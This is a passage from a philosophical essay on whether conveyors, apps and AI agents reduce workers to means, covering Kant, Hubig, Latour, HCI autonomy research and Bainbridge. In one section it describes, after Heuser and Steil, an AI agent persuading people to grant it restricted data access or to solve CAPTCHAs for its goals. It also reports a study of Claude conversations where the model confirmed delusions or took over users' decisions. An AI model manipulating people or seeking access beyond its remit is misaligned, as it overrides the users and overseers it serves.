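Work by the sociologists Johannes Weyer and Robin Fink (2011), which Hubig cites, suggests that people sometimes stop setting their own ends without being coerced. Many participants who shared tasks with autonomous technology assumed that when it took over some of the actions, it also took over responsibility for the goals, so they felt free to drop goals that were still theirs to pursue. Hubig concludes that people in this situation still have their autonomy but have misjudged whether they are exercising it.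 The participants were not employees under pressure to keep a job, so the finding is only indirect evidence about workplaces.

### Looking after a machine

A person can work to keep a machine running without becoming its means. A woman with failed kidneys, for example, might have a dialysis machine at home. Every evening she sets out the tubing, connects herself and starts the machine, which filters her blood while she sleeps. She wakes when an alarm sounds, and in the morning she disinfects the machine for the next night. Her doctor chose the treatment, the machine regulates the flow, and her evenings follow its timetable. She chooses little of the strategy and few of the means, and she works hard to keep the machine going. Yet it would be absurd to call her the machine's means, because the whole routine serves her own end of staying alive.

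She can hardly refuse, since she would probably die within weeks if she stopped. But her illness puts her in this position, and nobody is exploiting it. Now suppose the manufacturer supplied the machine only if she let it test experimental settings at night. Her routine might stay the same, but she would also be serving the manufacturer's end, and she would be in no position to refuse. Whether a person can refuse matters mainly when other people set the ends she serves.

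In the days of oil lamps, a lighthouse keeper trimmed the wicks, wound the clockwork that turned the lens and stayed awake to keep the lamp and the clockwork running. A harbour authority set the end when it hired him to help ships avoid the rocks. On Hubig's definition that end could still become his own, since he need only recognise it. One sign that he has recognised it, and doesn't only say so, is what he would do if the light stopped serving the ships. A keeper who cared about the ships would build a fire on the headland if the lamp broke, and would put the lamp out if he learned that it was leading them onto a new sandbank. A keeper who cared only about his wage and lodging would go on winding the clockwork, because he doesn't look after the machine for the sake of its purpose. Nobody has necessarily wronged him, since he may have chosen the job freely for ends of his own, as Kant's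 mason did.

A courier delivers meals by bicycle. An app shows her each address only after she has finished the previous delivery, then directs her turn by turn. The same directions would be no trouble for a tourist going to a museum, who has delegated only the choice of means and can stop for coffee whenever he likes. The courier did not choose where to go, does not know why she got this order and not another, and may get fewer orders if she leaves the route. Like the keeper, she can adopt the end she serves, since bringing dinner to hungry people is a good one. But she cannot act on her concern for her customers the way he could act on his concern for the ships. If she finds out that one customer is ill and another merely impatient, she cannot go to the ill one first.

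The courier is the most plausible example of the role premise so far, though that depends on how freely she can refuse orders. If she can turn down any order without a penalty and earn as much elsewhere, she is selling a service in the ordinary way and has agreed to let the buyer plan the route. If turning down orders would cost her the income she lives on, her acceptance of each trip is weak evidence of her ends. Her screen could show the same directions in either case, so an observer cannot tell from the technology alone whether the role premise is true of her.

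### Latour's challenge

All this assumes that people have ends of their own which a technical system might displace. The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected that assumption. In his actor-network theory, people and artefacts form networks in which they constantly change one another's aims and capacities. One of his examples is the speed bump. A driver slows down to protect her suspension, whatever she thinks of the speed limit, so the aim she acts on comes partly from the road. Hubig explains in his essay for Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić that Latour wanted to speak only of "intentional fragments", which take shape through their relations with technical and natural things. If Latour is right, technical systems cannot reduce people from setting ends to serving as means, because people never set their ends independently.

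The walker's bowl shows that a modest version of this is true. Hubig concedes much more, agreeing that a strict division between subjects and objects does not fit the mixtures of people and artefacts around us. Discussing Latour's networks, he also observes that anyone who uses an intermediary comes to depend on it, so a network increases both people's freedom and their dependence.

Hubig replies that even when we know what has shaped our aims, we still have to decide what to do about it. Once someone realises that a speed bump, an upbringing or a habit is influencing her, she can go along with the influence or try to change its causes, and she has to answer for either choice. So we must still justify our aims and rank some above others. He thinks Latour has to do this too. Latour proposed a "parliament of things", in which people would also speak for animals, computers and other non-humans,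 and decide together which new mixtures of people and artefacts to produce and how fast. Anyone who recommends such an institution is ranking aims and asking others to accept the ranking.

Alpsancar thinks that Hubig's and Latour's approaches can complement each other. As she explains it, Hubig believes that without justification our aims would be arbitrary, and we would simply follow authorities and customs. But she admits that nothing physically or psychologically forces people to reflect on whether their aims are justified, and that Latour can therefore avoid the demand for justification.

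Hubig's reply is convincing against the claim that nobody sets ends, but on its own it proves too much. He says that we stand in some relation to the forces that shape us whether or not we can influence them. In that sense a prisoner can reject his imprisonment, and the courier can reject her next order while carrying it out. If setting ends required only this, no technical system could stop anyone from doing it, and the role premise would always be false. The premise needs a stricter sense of setting ends, in which rejecting an end changes what happens. Hubig moves towards this sense when he says that ethics should ensure people can still withdraw from technology's demands. Power of this kind comes in degrees, which also answers Latour, because the courier can have less say than one who plans her own round even if she was never sovereign.

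In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disputed whether humans should willingly step aside for AI, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the Axios report said that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd" and distinguished AI that governs people from AI that carries out tasks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) adds that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

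In Hubig's terms, an AI system that drives a car chooses strategy and means, whereas one that governed a society would set that society's ends. Because he thinks a machine cannot recognise an end, he would have to say that people who let one govern them had stopped deciding on their ends rather than delegated the decision. But they would not necessarily be its instruments. If a superintelligent system looked after them well and needed nothing from them, they would be more like wards, who have no say over the ends but do no work for the system.

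### Four questions

To find out whether the role premise is true of a particular person, one has to ask four things.

1. *What end does the person's activity serve?* There may be more than one, as when a journey also supplies an insurer with data.
2. *Who set that end?* People can set an end by adopting it, as the first lighthouse keeper did, so it is not enough to find out who thought of it.
3. *Can the person refuse or revise the end at bearable cost?* It also matters who imposes the cost and whether anyone takes advantage of it.
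4. *What is left for the person to decide?* This covers strategy and means, and whether the person's own view of the end can affect how they do the work.

The role premise is most plausible when all three conditions hold: other people set the end, refusing it would have serious consequences for the person, and the work leaves hardly anything to decide. The tourist decides nothing about his route and the dialysis patient cannot safely stop, but neither has a complaint, because the end is their own. The firm sets the conveyor worker's end, and she decides little beyond how to free the next parcel. Whether the premise is true of her therefore depends mostly on what would happen to her if she asked for a say in the work, or left.

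## Whether a machine without aims of its own can use a person

Even if the conveyor worker's case comes out badly on every one of these questions, making the role premise true of her, it is not obvious who is treating her merely as a means. Kant addressed his rule to beings who act on principles. Kleingeld reads the ban as a limit on how people may reason about using one another, and a conveyor does not reason.

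O'Neill's reading does not avoid this, even though it concerns the worker's position and not anyone's thoughts. It still describes what happens when A uses B, and on Kerstein's definition A must have an end that B's participation is meant to serve. A rockfall has no aim, so it does not use the miner it traps, although he has no way to refuse.

An objector can point to the people behind the machine, criticise how it was built, blame the arrangement as a whole, or argue that some machines do have aims. Each answer changes the objection, and some leave no one to blame.

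### The people behind the machine

The simplest answer is that the firm uses the worker by means of the conveyor. The premise is about placing a person in a role, and the firm, not the conveyor, places her there. Although Marx wrote of the machine making use of the worker, he explained it in the same way. The philosophers Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, reason similarly about social media, where algorithms shape people's online identities. They hold that platforms do this mainly to serve the companies' financial interests, and conclude that it treats people as means and not as ends.

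This answer makes it possible to blame the firm in the usual way, because its managers can explain and change their decisions. But it also removes most of what was distinctive about the objection, because a foreman who handed the worker each parcel himself could commit the same wrong. The conveyor matters only because it runs without rest and keeps the managers out of sight. The firm can still reply that, with a fair contract, it does not use her *merely* as a means.

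It is harder to say who is using a worker when nobody intended the worker's role to turn out as it did. A depot might buy sorting software from one supplier and a scheduling program from another, and pay a speed bonus that its own staff requested. The sorting software sends more parcels to whichever station clears them fastest, and the scheduling program shortens breaks at any station with a backlog. Within a year, the quickest worker has no breaks or choices, although nobody planned this.

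People do not use someone just by foreseeing such a result or profiting from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who drops bombs only to kill enemy soldiers but foresees that the bombs will also harm bystanders. He harms the bystanders but does not use them. A runner who enjoys hearing a stranger sing along her route does not use the stranger either.

The depot's suppliers may be in a similar position to the runner, but the depot is not, because it intended the worker to clear parcels. It did not intend to leave her with nothing to decide, but on Kleingeld's reading that excuses the managers only until they find out. From then on they are using her under the new conditions, and they have to ask whether she agrees to those. Before that they may have been careless, but that is a different fault, since people can be careless towards someone they are not using.

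### A fault in the machine

Laitinen and Sahlgren's main proposal allows criticism of a machine without first finding someone to blame. They hold that the AI systems of their day were not moral agents, and so had no duties and could not literally respect or disrespect anyone. They compare these systems to hearts and clocks, which are subject to norms, rather than to stones and rivers, which are not. A heart ought to pump blood and a clock ought to show the time, so a stopped clock is not as it ought to be, though it has neglected no duty. Philosophers call such standards ought-to-be norms, as opposed to ought-to-do norms, which govern how agents act.

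Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that an AI system, like a clock, ought to do its job, but not in ways that damage people's autonomy. They work out what this involves by starting from the effects on the people concerned and asking what duties a moral agent would have in the machine's place. A human being ought not to coerce anyone, for example, so a system ought to be such that it does not "quasi-coerce" anyone. These norms give duties to the people who can do something about the machine, including engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators.

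An objector could apply this to a conveyor. It may move parcels very well and have no mechanical fault, but still be defective because of what it does to the worker. Laitinen and Sahlgren also remark that machines, unlike people, presumably have no right to preserve themselves. If so, keeping the conveyor running does not matter in itself, and only the interests of the people who want the parcels can be weighed against the worker's.

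The method is better suited to coercion than to use. Laitinen and Sahlgren's table of wrongs ranges from physical interference to denying that someone can decide for herself, but it omits using a person merely as a means. The victim still loses an option when a machine stands in for a coercer, but it is less clear what remains of the wrong when the machine stands in for someone who uses another person, because on Kleingeld's reading the wrong depends on how that person's user reasons. The worker still cannot refuse and has no say, so the method fits O'Neill's reading. On Kleingeld's reading, there is nothing for the method to condemn in the machine itself.

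A breach of an ought-to-be norm calls for repair, but it justifies blame only if someone failed in a duty to prevent or fix the fault. That would help the worker in the depot, who could demand a change without proving that anyone meant to use her. But her complaint would then be that the system is badly made and that certain people ought to fix it, not that somebody is using her. If they don't fix it, they may well wrong her by failing to protect her, but that is a weaker claim than the attribution premise.

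### Functions that nobody assigned

The fault may also lie in how a whole arrangement keeps itself going. The theologian Stefan Heuser and the roboticist Jochen Steil touch on this in their chapter on the control of AI in Richter, Drewitz and colleagues' *Zusammenwirken von natürlicher und künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). They take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea of a system as something that deals with a complex environment in a way that lets it keep reproducing itself. They contrast such a system, which registers people as part of its environment, with ordinary human life, in which people deal with tasks and carry on practices instead of merely fulfilling functions. On this view the worker is one of the conditions under which the system runs, like the voltage, rather than a component of it.

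Heuser and Steil do not develop the contrast into a theory of work, but an example shows what one might look like. A nurse on a night round takes her patients' temperatures. This task is part of the practice of nursing, which can also give her a reason not to do it, such as that a patient has finally fallen asleep. Now suppose the ward's record system raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than four hours old, and the ward loses money if it has too many alarms, so the nurse wakes the patient. She takes the temperature as she always did, but now she is supplying a number the system requires, and a sensor taped to the patient's skin could do that just as well.

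Heuser and Steil also adapt a scheme from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi that helps explain why an inspector might miss this change. External criticism applies general rules to a practice, while internal criticism holds the practice to its own stated values. Immanent criticism examines what keeps the practice intact, including things that nobody has written down as rules and perhaps nobody could. On the ward, an external critic may find that patients have consented and staff have had their breaks. An internal critic may find that the records are complete, as the hospital promised. Only an immanent critic would ask whether waking people for the sake of a record is still nursing.

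In Butler's *Erewhon*, a traveller reads the "Book of the Machines", a treatise that persuaded a country to destroy nearly three centuries' worth of inventions. Its writer argues that people have begun to serve their machines. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People help machines reproduce in the same way, by digging the coal, stoking the boilers and building the next engine. Because people prefer engines that serve them well, the engines improve from one generation to the next without wanting anything. The writer even expects machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their domestic animals, because the machines will depend on them. He is not reassured by this, and people who object to instrumentalisation are likewise not satisfied by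 good treatment.

Even if all this were true, the machines would not be wronging anyone. Clover needs the bee and feeds it nectar, but clover cannot owe the bee anything. People serving Butler's machines would lose more than the bee does, since they could have chosen their own aims. But this loss would wrong them only if it depended on someone who owed them better, and only other people could owe them that. Each stoker, mine owner and buyer of cheap cloth helps to keep the arrangement going, though none of them could end it alone. The Erewhonians did end it, but only after a civil war.

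Butler also presents the opposite view through another Erewhonian writer, who regards machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade, for example, is an extension of the forearm. In his preface, Butler traces this part of the book to a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view and, he says, eventually led him to the theory in *Life and Habit* (1877). If machines are limbs, looking after one is like looking after one's own hand, which is roughly the dialysis patient's position. The stoker is worse off because he looks after a limb that belongs to somebody else.

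On the structural answer, then, the main remedy is to repair the arrangement, which usually requires many people to act together. People can still be blamed if they could easily help but refuse, or if they stop others from helping. But the objector has to give up the phrase "merely as a means", because an arrangement does not treat people in any way. The objector then needs a new principle, perhaps that people ought not, if they can avoid it, to keep up an arrangement that reduces others to functions. The answer could also imply that acceptable arrangements are wrong. A church organist fulfils a function in the service, as a goalkeeper does in the team, but both take part in practices that they can judge and influence, so the objector must show more than that a system needs somebody to do what the worker does.

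### Machines that pursue goals

Butler's engines have no aims, but AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, at least behave as if they had some. Heuser and Steil think an AI system could realistically get people to do things in the world that serve its goals. It might persuade someone to give it access to restricted data, or to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. They suggest that a machine without a body might in this way have an indirect one, through the people it talks to.

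This case differs from the conveyor in a way that matters for Kerstein's definition. The belt stays jammed if the worker walks away, but if someone refuses to solve the puzzle, an agent can try another argument or ask somebody else, as it can on marketplaces where AI agents hire people. The person's contribution is a step in the agent's plan, and the agent changes the plan to secure it. This can also make refusal harder. A worker on a conveyor might discover that wedging a parcel at a certain angle gives her two minutes' rest, and she can use the trick for years. An agent running the depot may notice the lost minutes and send the awkward parcels to someone else.

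Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, provide an exact way to test whether having goals is enough. They wanted robots and software to be able to check actions against Kant's formula of humanity. Their model lists the possible actions, the consequences and what causes them, the goals of each action, and the people whom each action or consequence affects for better or worse. In words, their main definitions are:

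- An action treats a person *as a means* if the action, or something it causes, affects her and one of the goals would not come about without it.
- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects her for the better and none affects her for the worse.
- An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

Suppose an agent runs the conveyor and its only goal is to get a parcel delivered. It assigns the worker to clear a jam, which tires her, and the parcel goes out. The parcel would not have gone out if she had not cleared the jam, so the agent treats her as a means. The delivery does not affect her, so the agent does not treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the assignment. If her pay is added to the agent's goals, the rule permits the same assignment, because the pay benefits her. Her day is the same in both cases, and nobody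 has asked for her consent, which the definitions do not require.

In another respect the rule is stricter than Kant. If you hire a mason only because you want a house, paying him is a step towards the house and not one of your goals, so the rule forbids you to hire him. Lindner and Bentzen say they were not trying to give a correct interpretation of Kant, so this does not defeat their project. But it suggests that the difference between using someone acceptably and using her merely as a means does not lie in a list of goals.

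Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader definition, on which an action treats everyone its direct consequences affect as a means, whether or not a goal depends on affecting them. In their example, someone diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. The one person is a means only on the broader definition, since the five would be saved even if he survived. The broader definition could also cover the worker in the depot who lost her breaks, although nobody needed her to lose them. But both definitions count only people whom the agent knowingly affects. A scheduling program that holds no information about what breaks do for people would therefore use nobody, and the less a machine represented about people, the fewer of them it would count as using.

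Goal-directed behaviour seems to be enough for using someone in the neutral sense. A cat that wakes its owner at five to get fed is using the owner, and if miaowing fails it will try something else. But nobody thinks the cat has broken Kant's rule. On Kleingeld's reading, only a user who could make the use depend on consent as a matter of principle can be at fault for not doing so. Laitinen and Sahlgren think that many animals and intelligent machines can reason about means but cannot weigh the value of new ends, because instinct or a programmer supplies their fundamental ones. Heuser and Steil hold that generative language models can weigh considerations but do not judge. Both pairs wrote about systems earlier than today's, and both allow that later ones could be different.

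If an AI agent turned out to be a moral agent, people could blame it, and it could literally treat someone merely as a means. But the attribution premise is about machines with no aims of their own, so a conclusion about this agent would not apply to mills and conveyors. If the agent is not a moral agent, the blame falls on whoever gave it the goal, provided they knew it would recruit people. Someone who asks an agent to sort a thousand photographs, with no idea that a person will do the sorting, is more like the runner who enjoys the singing.

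### A firm with no owner

Imagine a delivery firm whose founder has died without heirs, in a country whose laws let the firm carry on by itself. Software leases the vans, sets the prices, pays the couriers well and spends any surplus on more vans. The firm has no shareholders or managers.

This leaves no owner to blame. The founder may have designed the couriers' jobs, but he can no longer change them. Each customer uses a courier for one trip, much as a passenger uses a bus driver, and has no say in which orders the courier may refuse. If the software is not a moral agent, it uses the couriers only in the sense that the cat uses its owner. So a courier might be unable to leave and have nothing to decide even though no one is treating her merely as a means. Yet her position could be exactly the same as when the founder was alive and treating her that way.

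It would be strange if the courier lost her complaint when the owner died, and Laitinen and Sahlgren's account explains why she need not. On their account, couriers ought to be able to refuse the firm's orders, and the technicians who maintain its software and the legislators who allow such firms have a duty to ensure that they can. On the structural answer, anyone who could help to reform the firm or close it down also has some responsibility for what it does to her. Both answers require somebody who can alter or stop the firm, but that person need not own it. If nobody could, the couriers would be like people who live below a volcano, badly placed but with no one to accuse.

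The firm still delivers people's dinners, so it does not run entirely for its own sake. Suppose it stopped delivering meals and delivered only spare parts for its own vans, funded by its savings. The couriers would then literally be means of keeping a system running, since the system would have no other result. Even so, a courier who knew this and could easily find other work might find the job pleasant, and it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged her. If she could not afford to leave, she would have a claim against the technicians and legislators who could change the firm, whether or not any of them had ever used her.

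## User autonomy in human-computer interaction

Somebody would have to redesign an ownerless firm's software to let its couriers refuse orders. Researchers in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them, have thought about such redesigns for decades. They ask whether a system leaves its users autonomous, but rarely whether it uses people. If the two questions always had the same answer, the objection would already have a practical remedy, including methods and measurements.

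### Control over what matters

*User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum's announcement of a 1996 workshop, describes a colleague they call Jim, who welcomed video-conferencing into his office. When his first call ended, he found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell who might be watching or listening. He fixed an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

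Friedman and Nissenbaum define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Jim's story shows why this does not require control over everything. He could happily leave the engineers to decide how the system sent his picture, but he needed to control when other people could see and hear him, because that mattered to his goals.

*User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), a report on a workshop of the same name, lists four ways a system can undermine autonomy. It may lack something the user needs. It may be too complex for the user to get it to do what it can. It may hide how it works, like a mail filter that deletes messages by rules the user cannot inspect. Or its makers may misdescribe it, so that the user expects things it cannot do. Friedman accepts that designers must sometimes limit autonomy, for instance for safety. She also notes that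 standard interfaces take away some choices but save people from having to learn each machine from scratch.

All four faults concern a system that hinders a user in pursuing her own goals. The conveyor worker, by contrast, is working toward the firm's goal. She would still be doing so if her station had a stop button, clear controls and an accurate manual, even though it would then have few of the faults on Friedman's list.

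Two cases that participants brought to the workshop come closer to hers. Ise Henin complained that online tutorials often serve the developer's goal of making people proficient with the product's features, regardless of what they came to do. Someone with one question has to work through a series of exercises. Mark Rosenstein's group built a training program in which students could find several correct ways to start a ship's steam plant, and those who explored them came to understand the plant well. The client, in a US Navy setting, wanted one procedure and told the group that there would be "no free-form light-offs". The Navy had good reasons, since crews rotate and a fixed routine is easier to follow under stress. Friedman advises designers to understand both the users' goals and the organisation's, but does not say whose should prevail when they conflict, which is the main question to settle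 in judging the objection.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, built a wider design method around such concerns. They ask designers to consider everyone a system affects, including people who never use it, such as the patients whose details are in a hospital's records system. Their table of twelve values that often matter in design includes autonomy, welfare, privacy and informed consent, but has no entry for freedom from being used as a means. They call the list incomplete, so a designer could add this value, but she would first need to know how it differs from autonomy.

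### What the field means by the word

Researchers in human-computer interaction do not agree on what autonomy is. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers on human agency or autonomy, published between 1990 and 2022 at one major conference and in five journals. All of them have "agency" or "autonomy" in their abstracts or keywords, but only 58 give an explicit definition. In another 55 the meaning is unclear or inconsistent. One paper about a cooperative game, for example, first ties agency to making decisions, then reports that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency in the shooting.

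Bennett and colleagues sorted the papers by four aspects. A paper could fall into several groups.

| Aspect | What the papers dealt with, and how many did so |
| --- | --- |
| Self-causality and identity | Carrying out actions (122), making decisions (99), outcomes that fit a person's values (41), how people come to have their values and goals (24) |
| Material and experiential | Actual power to do things (113), the feeling of having it (79) |
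| Time-scale | A few seconds (13), up to a few hours (113), days or longer (77) |
| Independence and interdependence | Acting without others (50), relying on others or acting with them (54) |

The objection is about the setting of ends, the highest of Hubig's three levels, but only 24 of the papers discuss where people's goals come from. Only 17 are mainly about work, compared with 32 on games, social media and entertainment, so researchers know less about people at work than about people playing games.

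The difference between having power and feeling that one has it matters most here, because people can have one without the other. In two of the papers, experimenters used electrical stimulation to make people's muscles respond to an event sooner than they would have on their own. When the experimenters delayed the stimulation slightly, but still triggered the movement before people would have responded themselves, people felt more strongly that the action was their own.

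Bennett and colleagues cite research by Lyndsey Bakewell and others on mobile workers whose employers monitored their performance remotely. The workers could schedule their own tasks and make some decisions. In exchange, they took on more stress and responsibility, did labour that nobody counted, and skipped toilet breaks. Bennett and colleagues warn that a feeling of autonomy can serve as an "alibi" for reducing people's real choices.

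### Autonomy as felt volition

When the papers in the review named a theory, it was most often self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to this theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Autonomy here means volition, the sense of acting willingly and in keeping with one's values. Researchers usually measure it by asking people in questionnaires how free they felt or how far they did something because they wanted to.

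Sebastian Deterding, whose study of video games Bennett and colleagues discuss, points out that the theory treats choice only as something that helps people find activities that suit them. A person's autonomy score therefore doesn't simply reflect how many options she has. A patient can score high if she willingly follows her doctor's advice, and a shopper choosing from forty brands can score low if she buys out of guilt. The theory also correctly accounts for the dialysis patient, whose evening routine is her own even though she has almost no options.

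Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan applied the theory to design in a framework called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). As Bennett and colleagues describe it, the framework asks designers to check whether a technology meets people's needs in several "spheres", from the interface to the user's wider life and society. A technology may meet a need in one sphere but not in another. For example, a game with responsive controls can satisfy a player's need for autonomy minute by minute and still keep him up long after he meant to stop.

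One of Deterding's players belonged to a competitive team and felt unable to leave its sessions when he wanted to. He might have reported little volition if asked on the evening of a session, but said he was doing just what he wanted if asked about his year. METUX improves on Friedman's list by making designers consider both the single session and the longer period. But its purpose is to support well-being, and a firm could meet every need METUX covers while using contented people for an end they have no say in.

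### Machines that give orders

Software can also pressure people through the way it addresses them. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, asked 80 adult smartphone owners in mainly English-speaking countries about times they disliked how an automated system addressed them. Eleven then kept a diary of irritating notifications for up to a week, gave interviews and took part in workshops.

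About a quarter of respondents described pushy systems, such as a self-checkout that repeatedly told a shopper to clear the bagging area. About a fifth described systems that played on their emotions, for instance with messages saying the system missed them. Because the researchers asked for bad experiences, these figures do not show how common such messages are.

The diaries and survey answers show that a message's tone reveals little about its purpose. A phone's bedtime reminder made one participant feel bad about not being ready to sleep. A game sent another a notification asking whether she was stressed and suggesting a break to play. Both messages sound concerned for the user, but the first is presumably for the user's benefit and the second mainly for the company's. Participants noticed this too. One said that when a system is friendly, he wonders whether it is trying to help him or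 the company.

One participant came closest to the objection, saying that "we need to treat people as agents, not as input and output". The broader complaint, that people have to adapt to systems and never the reverse, came up in seven of the eleven interviews and all three workshops, but in only 8% of the survey answers. Participants suggested modest remedies, such as letting people skip a therapy chatbot's question or pause the session. These changes would help people refuse particular demands, but would not give them a say in what the system is for.

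### Evidence from conversations with AI

Alberts and colleagues ran their survey in August 2022, when the messages people complained about were mostly scripted. A chatbot that can discuss anything may affect its users' goals more deeply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

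They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

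Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, though still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that AI's influence is useful in the vast majority of cases when people seek this sort of personal help.

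Signs that users had actually been misled or had acted against their values were rarer still. The first appeared in 0.048% of conversations and the second in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. They looked at each conversation in isolation, studied only one company's users, and warn that their figures are not precise.

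Little of this is evidence that anyone used these people. A man who lets Claude write every text to his girlfriend has given up much of his autonomy, but the texts serve his own aim of keeping her. Sharma and colleagues mention an extreme that resembles the objection, in which people become mere "substrates" through which AI lives, but their ratings record who made a judgement or decision, not who gained from it.

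Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. If a company trained its models to win approval, users might reward behaviour that disempowers them while helping to improve the product. The researchers tested this risk on 360 artificial prompts, using a program that scores answers during training. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

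### Overruled or used

Loss of autonomy and instrumentalisation can each occur without the other. Suppose an eighty-year-old woman has a pill dispenser that releases one painkiller every six hours. One evening her hip hurts badly, and she wants a second tablet even though she knows it could damage her kidneys. The drawer stays locked. Her doctor chose the setting to protect her health, and nobody profits from her waiting.

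The dispenser reduces the patient's autonomy, since it takes away control over something that matters a great deal to her. But no one is using her. Like Kleingeld's passer-by who resuscitates a jogger, the doctor is trying to help. The doctor does set an end for her by ranking her kidneys above her comfort, and this may wrong her, but the wrong is paternalism. The dispenser does not depend on anything she does, and the end is her own good, even if she would define it differently.

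Her complaint would be weaker if she had asked for the lock herself. Bennett and colleagues describe people who block distracting websites to protect their longer-term plans, and people with mild cognitive impairment who accept a veto on risky sites so that they can keep using the web independently. Both groups give up some control in the short term to have more in the long term.

Suppose a man tests a children's puzzle game from home, checking after every update that the screens still load and the buttons still work. He chooses his hours, decides what to try first and enjoys hunting for faults. He feels entirely free, and on Friedman's account his tools suit him perfectly. Yet all his work goes into maintaining the product, and nobody has asked him what it should be for.

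Suppose a firm sells a game to a new owner, who uses it to steer children towards gambling. Nobody tells the game's tester, who sees only screens and buttons, and his days do not change. He would be appalled to know. On Kleingeld's reading, the new owner uses him merely as a means, because he cannot genuinely consent to an end he has not heard of. But a questionnaire about how free he feels would give the same result before and after the sale, so it cannot show whose end he serves.

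A contented tester need not have a complaint. If the firm had kept the game as it was, told the tester what it was for and let him leave easily, he might have been in the position of Kant's mason, though not because he was contented.

### Asking about the purpose

A defender of self-determination theory can answer that this is a poor use of the theory. Volition includes acting in keeping with one's values, so a good questionnaire should also measure whether people endorse the purpose of what they do. Organismic integration theory, a branch of self-determination theory, describes how people adopt goals that first came from outside. It distinguishes people who act under pressure or out of guilt from those who have come to value the goal. With questions of this kind, a researcher could tell a tester who thinks the game is good for children from one who has never considered the matter.

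This is an improvement, but Bennett and colleagues found that researchers in the field had made little use of that branch. The theory also counts doing something for enjoyment as fully autonomous, so the tester, who enjoys finding faults, could score near the top without having any view about the game. The researcher would have to ask about the product's purpose separately from enjoyment of the task.

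Even then, he can only endorse the purpose he knows about. After the sale, he would sincerely endorse a game that no longer existed. Endorsement also doesn't always show that a purpose is someone's own. Anders described people who want to be as reliable as their equipment. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received more approval than average. Approval was well below average only when users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values, and many of those conversations included expressions of regret. People can report a loss of autonomy once they notice it, but they may be content until then.

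Low scores can also mislead. A father who gets up for a crying baby for the third time in a night may feel no volition, even though he is serving an end he would never give up. A sudden drop in scores at a depot after a software update would still be a good reason to investigate, because it might be the first sign that the work had become harder to refuse.

The investigator would then need facts that questions about feelings can't supply. A courier may sincerely believe in bringing people their dinners and say so in every questionnaire. But whether she could stop believing in it and still pay her rent depends on how the firm treats couriers who turn down orders. The firm's records of pay and assignments are better evidence of that than her answers.

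## People kept in automated systems to watch and to take the blame

Unlike a courier, who spends her shift doing something a customer wants done, some workers spend most of theirs waiting in case the machine that does the job fails. Companies usually create these jobs without planning to, because they automate what they can and still need somebody to look after the rest.

### The tasks nobody could automate

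In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the work that automation leaves to people is so hard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to get rid of them, but can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify. The operator keeps the others, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought about supporting. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic controls and either take over when they fail or call someone who can.

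Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may be no better than a beginner. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

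The operator's knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who steps in during an emergency has no time for this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

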